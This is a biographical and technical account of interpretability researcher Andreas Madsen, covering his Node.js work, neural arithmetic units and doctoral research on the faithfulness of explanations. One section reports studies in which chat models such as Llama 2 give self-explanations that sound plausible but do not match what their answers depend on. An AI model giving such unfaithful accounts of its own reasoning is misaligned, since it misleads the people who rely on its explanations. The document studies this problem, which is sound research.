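# Andreas Madsen: career and research from DTU and Distill to Mila and Guide Labs

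## Education at DTU, software work and first interest in interpretability (to 2018)

Andreas Madsen is a Danish machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how to explain models in terms people can understand. He finished a PhD at Polytechnique Montréal and Mila, a Montreal research institute, in November 2024. In February 2025, he announced on the social network Bluesky that he had joined Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable (Madsen, 2025).

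Madsen's doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), includes a hiring example that helps explain the basic terms of interpretability. Some hiring systems have favoured résumés that list "Chess club member" and marked down those that list "Women's Chess Club member". A recruiter who sees only a low score cannot tell that this happened. An explanation is anything that gives the recruiter the reason for the score. One common kind is an importance measure, which assigns each input word a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. A high number for "Women's" would let the recruiter identify the fault.

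That only works if the number is right. Suppose the model reacted to "Women's" but the importance measure gives its highest number to a harmless word further down the page. The recruiter then has an explanation that looks reasonable but is false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behavior. Madsen warns that an importance measure may be no better than choosing words at random. People cannot label the correct explanation for comparison, because the models are often too complex for anyone to know what it is.

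Madsen grants that an audit for gender bias might catch the chess club problem without explaining single predictions. His second example is a system that treated a computer science degree as a necessary qualification for a hospital typist. He argues that this fault would probably be found only by explaining the prediction itself, because it is so specific that nobody would think to test for it.

Most of the record of Madsen's early career comes from Madsen himself, chiefly from the acknowledgements in his thesis and a June 2019 interview on the podcast Practical AI, *Visualizing and understanding RNNs*. The main exception is his work on the software project Node.js, for which the code, discussion and release notes are public.

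### Studies

Madsen attended the H.C. Ørsted Gymnasium, a Danish upper secondary school, and then took bachelor's and master's degrees at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). He thanks both for teaching him philosophy and history, including the history of paradigm shifts in science, though he says this teaching was "mostly forced upon me". He traces the early high-level ideas of his doctorate to those lessons, and his thesis argues that interpretability needs new paradigms.

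He told Practical AI that he had read the book *Programming Collective Intelligence* before university and already had a fair idea of what he wanted to do. He took a five-year degree in what he calls mathematical engineering, starting before machine learning became fashionable. He told listeners who hoped to move from web development into research, as he had, that simple work with neural networks does not require that much mathematics, but that publishing on the difficult parts is "a long journey".

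Ole Winther supervised both of Madsen's theses at DTU. Madsen describes the supervision as mostly hands-off. Winther let him work on projects that interested him, mostly in natural language processing, and provided guidance and connections when they mattered.

Madsen's master's thesis, *Semi-Supervised Neural Machine Translation* (June 2017), deals with translation between languages when data is scarce. Neural translation systems normally learn from sentences paired with their translations, but few such pairs exist for many languages. Semi-supervised methods try to compensate by also learning from text that has no translation. Madsen drew mainly on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and on news texts from a yearly translation competition, and he set the experiments up to run on DTU's shared computers. The instructions for the code point to his own version of one programming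 library, because the library's maintainers had not yet accepted some of his corrections.

### Node.js and NearForm

Danish state support covered Madsen's education and basic living costs, which he says left him time for personal projects. He calls his work on Node.js the most influential of them. Node.js is a free program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside the browser, mostly on servers.

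Madsen's first large contribution was to Node.js's cluster module. A single copy of Node runs in one thread, so it cannot use all the cores of a modern processor. Node.js' *Cluster* documentation describes how a master process gets around this by starting several copies of the program, called workers, that share the same server ports. In version 0.6, the module was, in Madsen's words, "just a small extension" of an existing function for starting a new process. He opened a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) under the account name AndreasMadsen to make the module easier to set up and much more capable.

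The proposal had more than thirty items. They included restarting a server without downtime, shutting down workers gracefully, and having the master detect when a faulty worker kept crashing and restarting endlessly. He also added tests, and said the module had none before. The request was too big to merge whole, and Schlueter closed it in March 2012, after the work had moved into separate, smaller requests.

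One of the pieces that Dahl accepted, Madsen's *cluster improvements*, is built around a new type of object, the Worker, which represents one worker process. The object holds the worker's identity number, passes messages, and signals when the worker comes online, starts listening for connections or dies. It also records whether a dead worker shut down on purpose or by accident, so that a programmer can restart only the ones that crashed. The same change separated Node's internal messages from the programmer's messages, which travel between master and worker over the same channel. Node's internal messages now carry a special prefix, and Node keeps them from reaching the programmer's code.

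Madsen used the same Worker type in both the master and the worker. He had worried that this would turn the code into gibberish, since each side needs its own special cases, but he reported afterwards that the code had become a lot simpler. Looking back on the project, he writes that feedback from Dahl and Schlueter was instrumental in developing his "code-design taste", which he says has helped him in everything he has done since.

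On 16 January 2012, *Node v0.7.0* (Dahl, 2012) credited Madsen with improvements to the cluster module. A week later, *Version 0.7.1 (unstable)* (Schlueter, writing as isaacs, 2012) listed another addition by Madsen, a function for configuring the master. Both versions were experimental. The stable release followed in June, and *Node version 0.8.0* (Schlueter, 2012) put the "much more awesome" cluster module fourth in its summary of what was new. If Madsen's five years at DTU ran without a break up to his thesis in June 2017, he did most of this work before he started there.

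His later contributions to Node.js focused on showing what a running program is doing. Node programs are asynchronous, which means they carry on with other work while waiting for a file or a network reply. This is efficient but makes faults hard to trace. When a program fails, the programmer normally gets a stack trace, a list of the steps that led to the failure, but in asynchronous code that list tends to stop at the last wait. Madsen wrote a debugging module called trace that produces a much longer list, and a companion module, clarify, that removes Node's internal steps from it. He also worked on async_hooks, the part of Node.js that lets other software follow asynchronous operations. In *Node.js 9.3.0 (Current)*, Borins credits him with two additions to async_hooks. Node.js now lists him among its former collaborators, and he describes himself as a former core developer.

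The Node.js work probably also led to his first job after DTU. NearForm, a software company that invested heavily in Node.js, approached him after he graduated, though he attributes this to a friend, Emil Melgaard, who had recommended him without his knowing. Madsen thanks James Snell, Matteo Collina and Conor O'Neill at NearForm for their support, and the company went on to sponsor most of his work on his first research article.

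At NearForm he belonged to the team behind Clinic Bubbleprof, which Collina led. NearForm's *Introducing Clinic Bubbleprof, a Unique Way to Visualise Node.js Code* describes how the tool groups a program's asynchronous operations, measures how long each group waits and maps the delays. A programmer can then see whether the program's own code, a third-party module or an outside system is slowing things down. NearForm reported that the tool had already exposed inefficiencies in Fastify, a web framework, and in Node.js itself. Bubbleprof gets its data through async_hooks, according to NearForm's *Clinic.js rises to the top in diagnosing Node.js performance issues*, so Madsen knew the underlying machinery well. The job was to turn a system's hidden behaviour into a picture that a person could act on, which is close to what he did next in research, although a server's behaviour is far easier to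 measure than the reasons behind a neural network's prediction.

Madsen also freelanced in machine learning from about 2017. When Practical AI asked for his advice to others considering it, he said, "I don't know if I would recommend it." Clients paid him by the day but expected a working product at the end. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was still too much of a research field for him to promise one. A client who paid for three months of work and got a failed system would not be satisfied that the freelancer had learned something. So he tended to offer older statistical methods that he was confident would work. He found them less exciting, and gave this as his reason for spending the rest of his time on research.

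### Where the interest in interpretability came from

Madsen has given two accounts of what drew him to interpretability. They involve different people and lead to different arguments.

The account in Madsen's thesis begins in the summer of 2015, when he was still a student and worked with Joel Raucq at a company called Founders on a prototype search engine for recruiters. The project made him realize that imperfect people will use even a perfect model. A recruiter given an unbiased list of candidates can still choose among them by prejudice, and a better model would not prevent that.

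Madsen writes that he thought about this for a long time after the job ended, and eventually found an answer: "if we model the recruiter, we can also explain them and their bias". This would mean training a model to predict which candidates a particular recruiter picks, and then explaining that model. If the explanation shows that the word "Women's" lowers a candidate's chances, it has revealed a bias that the recruiter may not have been aware of. Madsen hoped this could lead to real change.

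This appealing argument depends on two assumptions that he does not discuss there. The first is that the model arrives at the recruiter's choices for the recruiter's own reasons, although a model can predict a person well by relying on something else that correlates with those reasons. The second is that the explanation is faithful to the model. Otherwise, people will use it to accuse or clear somebody on false grounds. His doctoral research worked on the second problem, but better faithfulness would not solve the first.

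The other account comes from the podcast, where the hosts asked how he had become interested in visualising neural networks. He mentioned a long-standing interest in design, and then a conference "some years ago" at which a Danish bank presented a model for predicting whether customers could repay a loan. The bank was very pleased with the model and said that it outperformed advisers with degrees in finance, a claim Madsen suggested treating with some scepticism. The bank's main problem was that the advisers, who made the final decision, did not trust the model, which sometimes contradicted their training. Sometimes they ignored it.

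An adviser who did follow the model had no reason to give a customer who was upset by a refusal. Madsen said that as such systems spread beyond loans, people might be unable to contest decisions that shape their lives. He was worried about people learning to trust the model, rather than about a hostile machine, and said that when they disagreed with it, "that's just how it is".

He later asked the people from the bank how they dealt with this. He remembered them describing some rounding of the numbers, with colours and arrows, and was struck by how lightly they took the question. His complaint is reasonable, and it can be taken further than he took it in the interview. Colours and arrows might win over a doubtful adviser, but if they don't match what the model is doing, the adviser has given up a healthy suspicion and is worse off. In 2019 Madsen told the bank story mainly as one about trust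 and communication. By 2024 the risk of misleading people had become a central concern for him, and he writes in his thesis that false explanations may create false confidence in a model's behaviour.

Madsen gave both accounts from memory, the recruiter story nine years afterwards, and he did not date the conference, so it is unclear which experience came first. The accounts do not conflict. Explanation exposes a person's bias in the recruiter story, while in the bank story it helps the adviser who has to rely on a model and the customer affected by the result.

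Neither experience immediately led to a research project. Madsen recalls thinking about interpretability for many years while most professors discouraged him from working on it because they thought it was not worth the time.

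## Independent research: the Distill article and neural arithmetic units, 2018 to 2020

Madsen's first research publication was an article in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. Academic journals mostly publish PDFs, which suit printing, but *Distill* published web pages with interactive diagrams. Michael Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, announced its launch as an "interactive, visual journal for machine learning research".

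Distill was small, with 12 papers by August 2018. Few researchers had the design skills the format required, so the volunteer editors helped authors improve their articles, which could take 20 to 80 hours each. The same editors then had to accept or reject those articles. In *Distill Update 2018*, the editors admitted that some authors had received a "slow and indecisive" review.

Madsen had no supervisor or research colleagues at the time, and he recalls "going in mostly blind". Distill rejected his article three times. Each time Chris Olah, who ran the journal with Ludwig Schubert, sent clear and constructive comments, and Madsen is sure that he would not have succeeded as an independent researcher without them. He told Practical AI that the article was published about eight months after he finished the text, and that months could pass without news. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* came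 out on 25 March 2019 and lists NearForm, his sponsor, as his affiliation.

### Comparing what networks remember

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time, combining each new item with its own output from the step before. Information from the start of a text can therefore, in principle, reach the end. Training traces how much each earlier step contributed to an error. In a simple RNN, that contribution shrinks towards zero over many steps, so the network never learns to use information from much earlier in the sequence. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when something earlier changes slightly.

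Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, compared three components that are meant to help recurrent neural networks (RNNs) retain information for longer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) unit has an internal memory cell, with gates that control what enters and leaves. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell. The Nested LSTM, which Moniz and Krueger had recently proposed, puts a second LSTM inside the first to hold more information for longer. All three work in theory, but their ranking in practice changes from one application to the next, and it is not clear why.

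Researchers usually compared such units by how accurately they predicted the next letter of a text. Madsen objected that a network can score well on this while forgetting nearly everything, because the end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning. Moniz and Krueger had also plotted the activity of single memory cells. Madsen thought these plots showed little about memory in general, since each depends on the feature that cell tracks.

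He therefore changed the task to one like autocomplete on a phone. The network reads a text letter by letter and predicts the whole current word after each letter. It also predicts the word at the space before it, using only the preceding text. Madsen trained one network of each kind on 456,896 passages of up to 200 characters from text8, a standard collection of text.

To see what each network was using, he measured what he calls connectivity:

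connectivity = size of ∂(score of the correct word at the chosen position) / ∂(input at an earlier position)

The article colours each earlier character green according to how strongly the score of the correct word would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent that character. When a reader moves the pointer to another letter, the colours and the network's suggestions change at once. Madsen programmed the diagrams himself, and told Practical AI that this quick feedback builds an intuitive understanding.

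The word "grammar" appears twice in his sample text. The first time, there is little context, and none of the networks suggests the word until it has at least four letters. The second time, the GRU network suggests it after one letter, while the LSTM and Nested LSTM networks again need at least four. After two letters of "learning", the GRU and LSTM networks both suggest the right word. The GRU network gives it a higher probability and shows a stronger connection to the earlier word "advanced". The Nested LSTM network barely uses the earlier text and suggests common words that begin with "l".

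The GRU network had an overall test accuracy of 52.01%, the LSTM network 51.40% and the Nested LSTM network 47.10%. Madsen also broke accuracy down by how many letters of the word the network had already seen. The GRU network did better early in a word and the LSTM network did better later, a difference that their similar overall accuracies don't show. This breakdown is probably the best evidence in the article, because it doesn't depend on a few chosen words.

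Madsen warns that the findings may not hold for other datasets or training settings, and he told Practical AI that "GRU is better at long-term memorization" would be the wrong lesson. Because there was only one network of each kind, the gap of 0.6 percentage points between the top two could also be due to chance. He wanted to contribute the method, which uses only inputs and outputs and so can compare very different designs.

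Connectivity is an importance measure, so it may not faithfully show what the network uses, a weakness Madsen does not discuss in the article. Given the first letter of "schools", the LSTM network seems to draw on almost the entire sentence, yet its suggestions are far off. Madsen concludes that it can remember the context but not understand it. However, the green colouring may overstate how much the network uses those words, since a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. The article gives no way to tell which explanation is right. Madsen later tested gradient-based explanations during his doctorate.

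### Why networks are bad at arithmetic

Madsen's next project avoided that difficulty because the right answers in arithmetic are known. He met Alexander R. Johansen, then a research assistant, at a local conference, and Johansen suggested that they work together. Their collaboration led to two papers. The second, *Neural Arithmetic Units*, received a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers, at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

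Ordinary neural networks can learn to multiply, but only for numbers like those in their training data. In *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden units to multiply two numbers between 1 and 2, and it became almost perfect within that range. When they tested it on numbers between 2 and 6, where the answers run from 4 to 36, its mean squared error was 37, so it typically missed by about 6. The network had fitted a surface to its examples, but nothing built into it made that surface follow multiplication outside the training range.

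Andrew Trask and colleagues had tried to supply that notion in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018). Their unit, the NALU, has one part for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a gate that chooses between them. Madsen told Practical AI in June 2019 that the unit could be used to recover an unknown physical law, since such laws typically consist of additions and multiplications. He already thought then that the gate "doesn't work at all".

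Two DTU students, Raja Shan Zaker Kreen and William Frisch Møller, first showed Madsen and Johansen that the NALU did not train consistently. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) describes several causes. Both parts of the NALU settle early in training, and the gate then moves towards one of them more or less at random. If it moves towards the wrong part, the right one stops receiving a training signal.

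The multiplying part, which they write as NAC•, has problems of its own. It relies on the fact that adding logarithms is the same as multiplying:

NAC•: z = exp( w₁ log(|x₁| + ε) + w₂ log(|x₂| + ε) + … )

Here x₁ and x₂ are inputs, w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so −2 times 3 comes out as 6. A weight of −1 means division, and dividing by an input of 0.001 makes the output a thousand times larger. Even a slightly negative weight can make the output very large when an input is near zero, which is where the values inside a network normally start. Allowing division therefore makes multiplication harder to learn as well.

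### The new units

Madsen and Johansen gave up both division and the gate, and built two separate units. The Neural Addition Unit (NAU) is a weighted sum whose weights must stay between −1 and 1:

NAU: z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. The Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) keeps its weights between 0 and 1:

NMU: z = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) × (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂) × …

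If the inputs are 3, 5 and −2 and the task is to multiply the first by the third, the correct weights are 1, 0 and 1. The first factor is 1 × 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The second is 0 × 5 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the 5 has no effect. The third is 1 × (−2) + 1 − 1 = −2. The product is −6, with the right sign, and the same weights work for any other three inputs.

This doesn't work when weights are between 0 and 1. If the second weight were 0.5, its factor would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3 and the answer would be −18. Madsen and Johansen therefore add a penalty during training that is zero when every weight is a whole number and largest when the weights are halfway between whole numbers. They phase it in after a warm-up period so that the weights can first get close to a solution.

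A trained unit is also easy to interpret, because anyone can read the formula off its weights. Researchers call this an intrinsic explanation, meaning one that comes from the model's design. Connectivity is a post-hoc explanation, computed afterwards for a model that was not built to be explained. Madsen had worked on both kinds within two years.

### How well the units worked

For the main experiment, Madsen and Johansen gave each model a list of 100 numbers. The model had to find two overlapping stretches of the list, sum each one, and then add, subtract or multiply the two sums. They trained the models on numbers between 1 and 2 and tested them on numbers between 2 and 6. They trained every model 100 times from different random starting points.

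They also applied a strict standard for success that they had developed in their first joint paper. A model that only approximates the rule can still have a low average error, so they counted a run as a success only if its error on the larger numbers was below that of a nearly perfect solution, one whose addition weights were each off by 0.00001.

| Operation | New units | The matching part of the NALU | Full NALU | Plain linear model |
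|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 98% | 31% | 0% | not tested |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 100% | 14% | 7% |

Comparing 98% with 0% on multiplication is somewhat unfair, because the NALU had to learn which operation to use, while Madsen and Johansen's model was built with an addition layer followed by a multiplication layer. The model that scored 31% is a better comparison because it had the same layout. On addition and subtraction, the older unit was just as reliable, and the gain was mainly in speed and cleaner weights.

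To find out which change mattered, they also gave the old multiplication unit the NMU's weight limits and penalty. This helped, but not enough when the layer had many inputs, so the new formula itself seems important.

In another test, the model had to multiply a sequence of handwritten digits given as images. The NMU trained on sequences of two digits and could handle much longer ones. But the part of the network that read the images could learn wrong values for the digits. It might output 81 for a nine, which a weight of 0.1 would turn back into 9, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The answer would be right, but the weights would be misleading. Madsen and Johansen needed a further penalty to prevent this.

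The paper's conclusion that the units support "all input ranges" is too strong, because in its own experiments no model learned the multiplication task from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2. Madsen and Johansen acknowledge that they left the gate unsolved and that learning division is impractical.

### Later tests of the units

In *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) reviewed the field and ran their own benchmark, training units on two inputs from nine number ranges. They judged the NAU the best unit for addition and subtraction and the NMU the best for multiplication. They also recommended Madsen and Johansen's experiment as the standard for two-layer tasks. They thanked Madsen for discussions, so the review was not wholly independent, but they also reported failures. The NAU succeeded on every range with two inputs but failed to learn addition on some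 ranges with eight irrelevant inputs added. The NMU performed poorly on some ranges of negative numbers.

In their 2022 paper, Mistry and colleagues explain why negative numbers cause trouble. For −2 × −1.8 = 3.6, the correct weights are 1 and 1. Weights of −1/6 and −1/2 also give exactly 3.6, because the factors become 1.5 and 2.4, but they give wrong answers for other numbers. Training can push the weights toward this false solution. Since they cannot go below 0, both stop at 0, and the unit ignores both inputs. The remedy Mistry and colleagues propose multiplies the inputs by random numbers during training and cancels the effect in the output. It solved the two-input task on all nine ranges, but with an addition layer in front it still failed on the range from 1.1 to 1.2.

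Work on this kind of unit has continued, for example with *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025), but it remains a niche. Other approaches have since gone further, such as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), whose networks provably learn addition and multiplication exactly. Unlike Madsen's units, these networks are trained on intermediate steps as well as answers, which makes the task easier.

### Working as an independent researcher

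Madsen's freelance work left part of each year free for what he called volunteer research with the university. NearForm also gave him flexibility after the Distill article. DTU lent the pair many processors that, in Madsen's words, "nobody was using anymore". The topic suited these resources because the models were tiny, although the main comparison alone took 1,100 training runs of up to five million steps each.

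Madsen gave advice that fits this experience in TWIML AI's *Neural Arithmetic Units & Experiences as an Independent ML Researcher* (2020), a June 2020 podcast interview. He discussed the difficulty of working with limited resources, the importance of finding collaborators, and the need to keep expectations low when submitting to conferences, since acceptance might take a few tries. His own progress depended heavily on other people's generosity, Olah's above all, but that help did not stay available. Distill's editors stopped running the journal in July 2021. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they called feedback and mentorship its largest function behind the scenes, and said that providing it on top of their jobs had burned them out.

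Publishing did not quickly lead to a position either. PhD programmes had rejected Madsen at least 50 times over the previous years. In January 2020 he won a place in the Google AI Residency, a research training programme, so he did not apply for a PhD that year. After the pandemic began, Google cancelled the residency and all his backup plans fell through. Sarath Chandar, a professor at Mila, then saw his work and invited him to do a PhD, which Madsen calls "some incredible luck".

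## Doctoral research at Mila and Polytechnique Montréal, 2020 to 2024

Madsen started his PhD in September 2020, according to Chandar Lab's *Publications by Andreas Madsen*. He enrolled at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school affiliated with the Université de Montréal, and worked at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, whose researchers hold posts at several universities. Sarath Chandar, who had invited him, works at both Mila and Polytechnique. Chandar introduced him to Siva Reddy of Mila and McGill University, who became his co-supervisor.

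Madsen writes that neither supervisor knew much about interpretability at the start, but that both supported him throughout. He also credits Been Kim and Sara Hooker as influences. He calls Kim's talk on interpretability at NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, "hugely influential" after years of discouragement from professors. Hooker's work on faithfulness shaped much of his thesis, and she later invited him to give the first talk at Cohere for AI. He had little luck with the usual scholarships, but five Danish foundations gave him some support.

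The thesis draws on five papers and lists what each author did. Madsen wrote nearly all the text, including a 2022 survey of post-hoc methods, and ran every experiment in the two studies from 2024. His supervisors suggested some of the direction. Reddy proposed developing a measure of faithfulness and, later, the work on self-explanations, and Chandar suggested writing a position paper.

### Masking words and retraining

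Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, researchers test whether hiding the supposedly important words hurts the model's accuracy more than hiding random words. But a model trained on complete sentences may also fail because a sentence with hidden words is unlike its training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. In 2019 Hooker and three colleagues proposed a remedy for image models called ROAR (remove and retrain). It hides the supposedly important parts of the images throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much worse that model does.

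*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) shows that ROAR can fail to recognize a faithful explanation. Its example is the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose an importance measure correctly gives "great" the highest score. ROAR masks that word, replacing it with a symbol for missing text, and retrains the model. The model can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy barely falls.

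Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the importance scores on the retrained model. That model now depends on "liked", so a faithful measure will give "liked" a high score and the next round will mask it. Each round masks another 10% of the words until all are masked. On an artificial problem in which four of 16 input numbers carried the same useful information, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but the original ROAR did not.

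They used eight datasets for the main experiment: two of film reviews, two of hospital records, one of sentence pairs, and three of synthetic stories with questions. They compared a recurrent network with RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model pretrained on a large body of text, and trained each model five times.

They tested four importance measures. The first, attention, uses the weights the recurrent network applies when it combines information from different positions in the text. The second is the gradient, which Madsen had used to colour the letters in his Distill article, and the third multiplies the gradient by the input. The fourth, integrated gradient, averages 50 gradients computed at points between an empty input and the real one, so it takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

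To summarize each result, they plotted accuracy against the share of words masked and compared areas:

faithfulness score = (area between the random-masking curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random-masking curve and the accuracy at 100% masking)

A score of 100% means masking the top words immediately destroyed the model's accuracy. Zero means the explanation did no better than choosing words at random, and a negative score means it did worse.

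| Task | Importance measure | Recurrent network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| | Integrated gradient | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST) | Gradient | 7.6% | 26.1% |
| | Integrated gradient | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Questions about synthetic stories (bAbI-3) | Gradient | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| | Integrated gradient | 25.9% | −27.9% |

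On the sentence pairs, integrated gradient was the best measure for RoBERTa but worse than random for the recurrent network. On the synthetic stories, it was worse than random for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they could not recommend any one measure. Integrated gradient was rarely worth the extra computation. Attention did well on most tasks, although several earlier papers had dismissed it as an explanation.

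The plain gradient's score for the recurrent network on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, was 3.1%, which is within the margin of error of zero. This is a good reason not to trust the colours in the Distill article without checking them, though it doesn't show that they were wrong, because the article used different networks and a different task.

Vaibhav Adlakha wrote the method section and programmed several of the datasets. Nicholas Meade studied how strongly attention concentrates on a few words, and reviewed the code.

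The paper acknowledges Recursive ROAR's two main weaknesses. The method retrains the model at every step, so it measures how faithful an explanation tends to be for a type of model, and a company can't be certain that the result holds for the particular model it has deployed. The masking can also give away the answer. If it removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive. This leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

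### Building the test into the model

Madsen next tried to remove the need for retraining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) changed how the model learns its task so that inputs with missing words would resemble its training data.

Models like RoBERTa first learn language by filling in masked words, usually with only about 15% of a text masked. Developers then fine-tune them for a particular task on complete texts, which may make them lose what they learned about the mask symbol. Masked fine-tuning leaves half of the examples in each training step complete. In each of the others, it masks a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%.

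The change did not reduce ordinary accuracy on any of the 16 datasets. When every word was masked, a normally fine-tuned model did worse than one that always picks the most common answer, which suggests it was behaving erratically. Masked fine-tuning fixed this. Chandar also found a statistical test that compares the model's internal activity on masked texts with its usual range. The test flagged almost none of them, although such a test can never prove that an input is in-distribution.

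Researchers can then mask words and measure faithfulness on the model they intend to use. The gradient's faithfulness score rose from 26.1% under Recursive ROAR to 40.4% on short film reviews, and from 57.8% to 96.3% on one set of synthetic stories. Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect because leaked answers lower the Recursive ROAR scores.

Because measuring faithfulness takes little computation, they could also search directly for the most faithful explanation. Their method, beam search, looks for the order of masking words that lowers the model's performance most. It tries masking single words, keeps the few most damaging choices, extends each by another word and repeats. On the short film reviews, it scored 187.3%.

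Scores can exceed 100% because some measures distinguish words that support the answer from words that count against it. For example, the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" is negative. Masking "unfulfilling" but leaving "handsome" could push the model towards the opposite answer, which would make its accuracy lower than with a blank text.

Beam search has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it optimises the quantity that the test scores. But a simpler method, which masks each word once and records the effect, reached 171.3% without such a search, so the improvement does not come from the optimisation alone. The thesis's claim that masked fine-tuning results in "consistently faithful explanations" is too strong, because one version of the gradient multiplied by the input still scored −12.2% on these reviews.

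The paper received a spotlight at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which Chandar Lab says placed it in the top 3.5%. The method has practical limits. Developers must decide to use it before they train the model, and the running time of beam search grows with the square of the text's length. The method also relies on the mask symbol used to train models like RoBERTa. The models behind chatbots, which are trained to predict the next word, have no such symbol.

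### Asking chat models to explain themselves

Chat models will explain their own answers, often without being asked. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) looked for a way to check these explanations using only the text a model produces.

In one of their examples, the text is "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom." The question is "Where is Mary?", and the options are hallway, office and unknown. The largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, correctly answered "office". The researchers then told it to redact the words needed to answer the question, and it redacted both "office" and "bathroom". They gave the redacted text to the model in a new session, so that the earlier conversation could not influence it, and repeated the question. If the redaction had been a faithful explanation,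 the model should have answered "unknown", but it answered "office" again.

The redaction looks right to a person because the text no longer gives Mary's location, but it did not remove what this model's answer depended on. Perhaps the model was guessing between the two possible places. In another test on the same text, the researchers asked the model for an edit that would make the answer "hallway", and it sensibly changed "office" to "hallway". In a new session it still answered "office", which also suggests that its answer depended on something other than the place name.

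The model did pass when the researchers asked it to list the important words. It named "back" and "office", and when they masked both, it answered "unknown". "Back" hardly seems necessary, but the test does not penalise extra words. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass by redacting everything, though they did not see this happen.

They ran these tests on five chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and four datasets, counting only questions the model had first answered correctly. On film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation was edits that reversed the answer (counterfactuals) for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful word lists on two of the other datasets but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people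 should not trust self-explanations in general. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI keeps changing the models and partly because they feared its licence terms could make them liable for damages if the results were unfavourable.

An explanation can pass the counterfactual test and still reveal almost nothing about which words mattered. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to make a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible, it wrote a glowing new review. The new session classified this review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which models easily produce counterfactuals that change the answer, but not with minimal edits.

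A failure isn't conclusive either, because another prompt or another run might succeed. Madsen and his supervisors ran each prompt once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should account for how a model's answers and explanations vary between runs.

These results describe models from 2023, and newer ones seem to do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's self-explanations helped other models predict what it would do in related cases. They helped for every model tested, but even for the best ones they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. This measure also differs from Madsen's. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models give more faithful counterfactuals, but that one style of prompt made the counterfactuals more like human reasoning and less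 faithful. Madsen's warning about convincing explanations therefore still seems sound.

### The case for a new paradigm

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that both established approaches to interpretability have failed. Supporters of intrinsic explanation believe people can explain a model only if its architecture was designed for it, while supporters of post-hoc explanation believe that, with enough effort, people can explain any model after training. The paper compares this to the 17th-century dispute over whether light is a particle or a wave, in which neither side had the whole answer. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University contributed theoretical criticisms of post-hoc methods and pointed out two of the alternatives the paper discusses.

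They argue against intrinsic explanation because usually only part of the model is understandable. Attention weights, for example, are easy to read. But by the time a recurrent network applies them, it has already mixed information between words, so a high weight at one word may reflect information from other words. Simple models such as decision trees avoid this problem but cannot compete with large language models, and most companies lack the expertise to build something better.

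They argue against post-hoc explanation by citing a long cycle in which researchers propose a method and others then show that it is unfaithful. Importance measures that are supposed to explain the same prediction often disagree. Researchers who looked inside language models for knowledge of grammar found equally strong signs of it in untrained models. They acknowledge that this record cannot prove that a good post-hoc method will never appear. Their stronger argument is that nobody could recognize such a method without a reliable test.

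They propose training general-purpose models to support explanation without restricting their architecture. Faithfulness measurable models are one way to do this. Another is to train a model so that a chosen method explains it faithfully. They also include models that explain themselves, but know of no way to make those explanations faithful.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that every model and every explanation simplifies something, and that a post-hoc explanation can be valuable if people know its limits and validate it. Madsen and his co-authors partly agree, accepting post-hoc explanations in drug discovery, where a laboratory experiment can check the hypothesis an explanation suggests. No such experiment can check an explanation of why a bank refused a customer a loan, so the defence is weakest in the kind of case that first drew Madsen to the subject.

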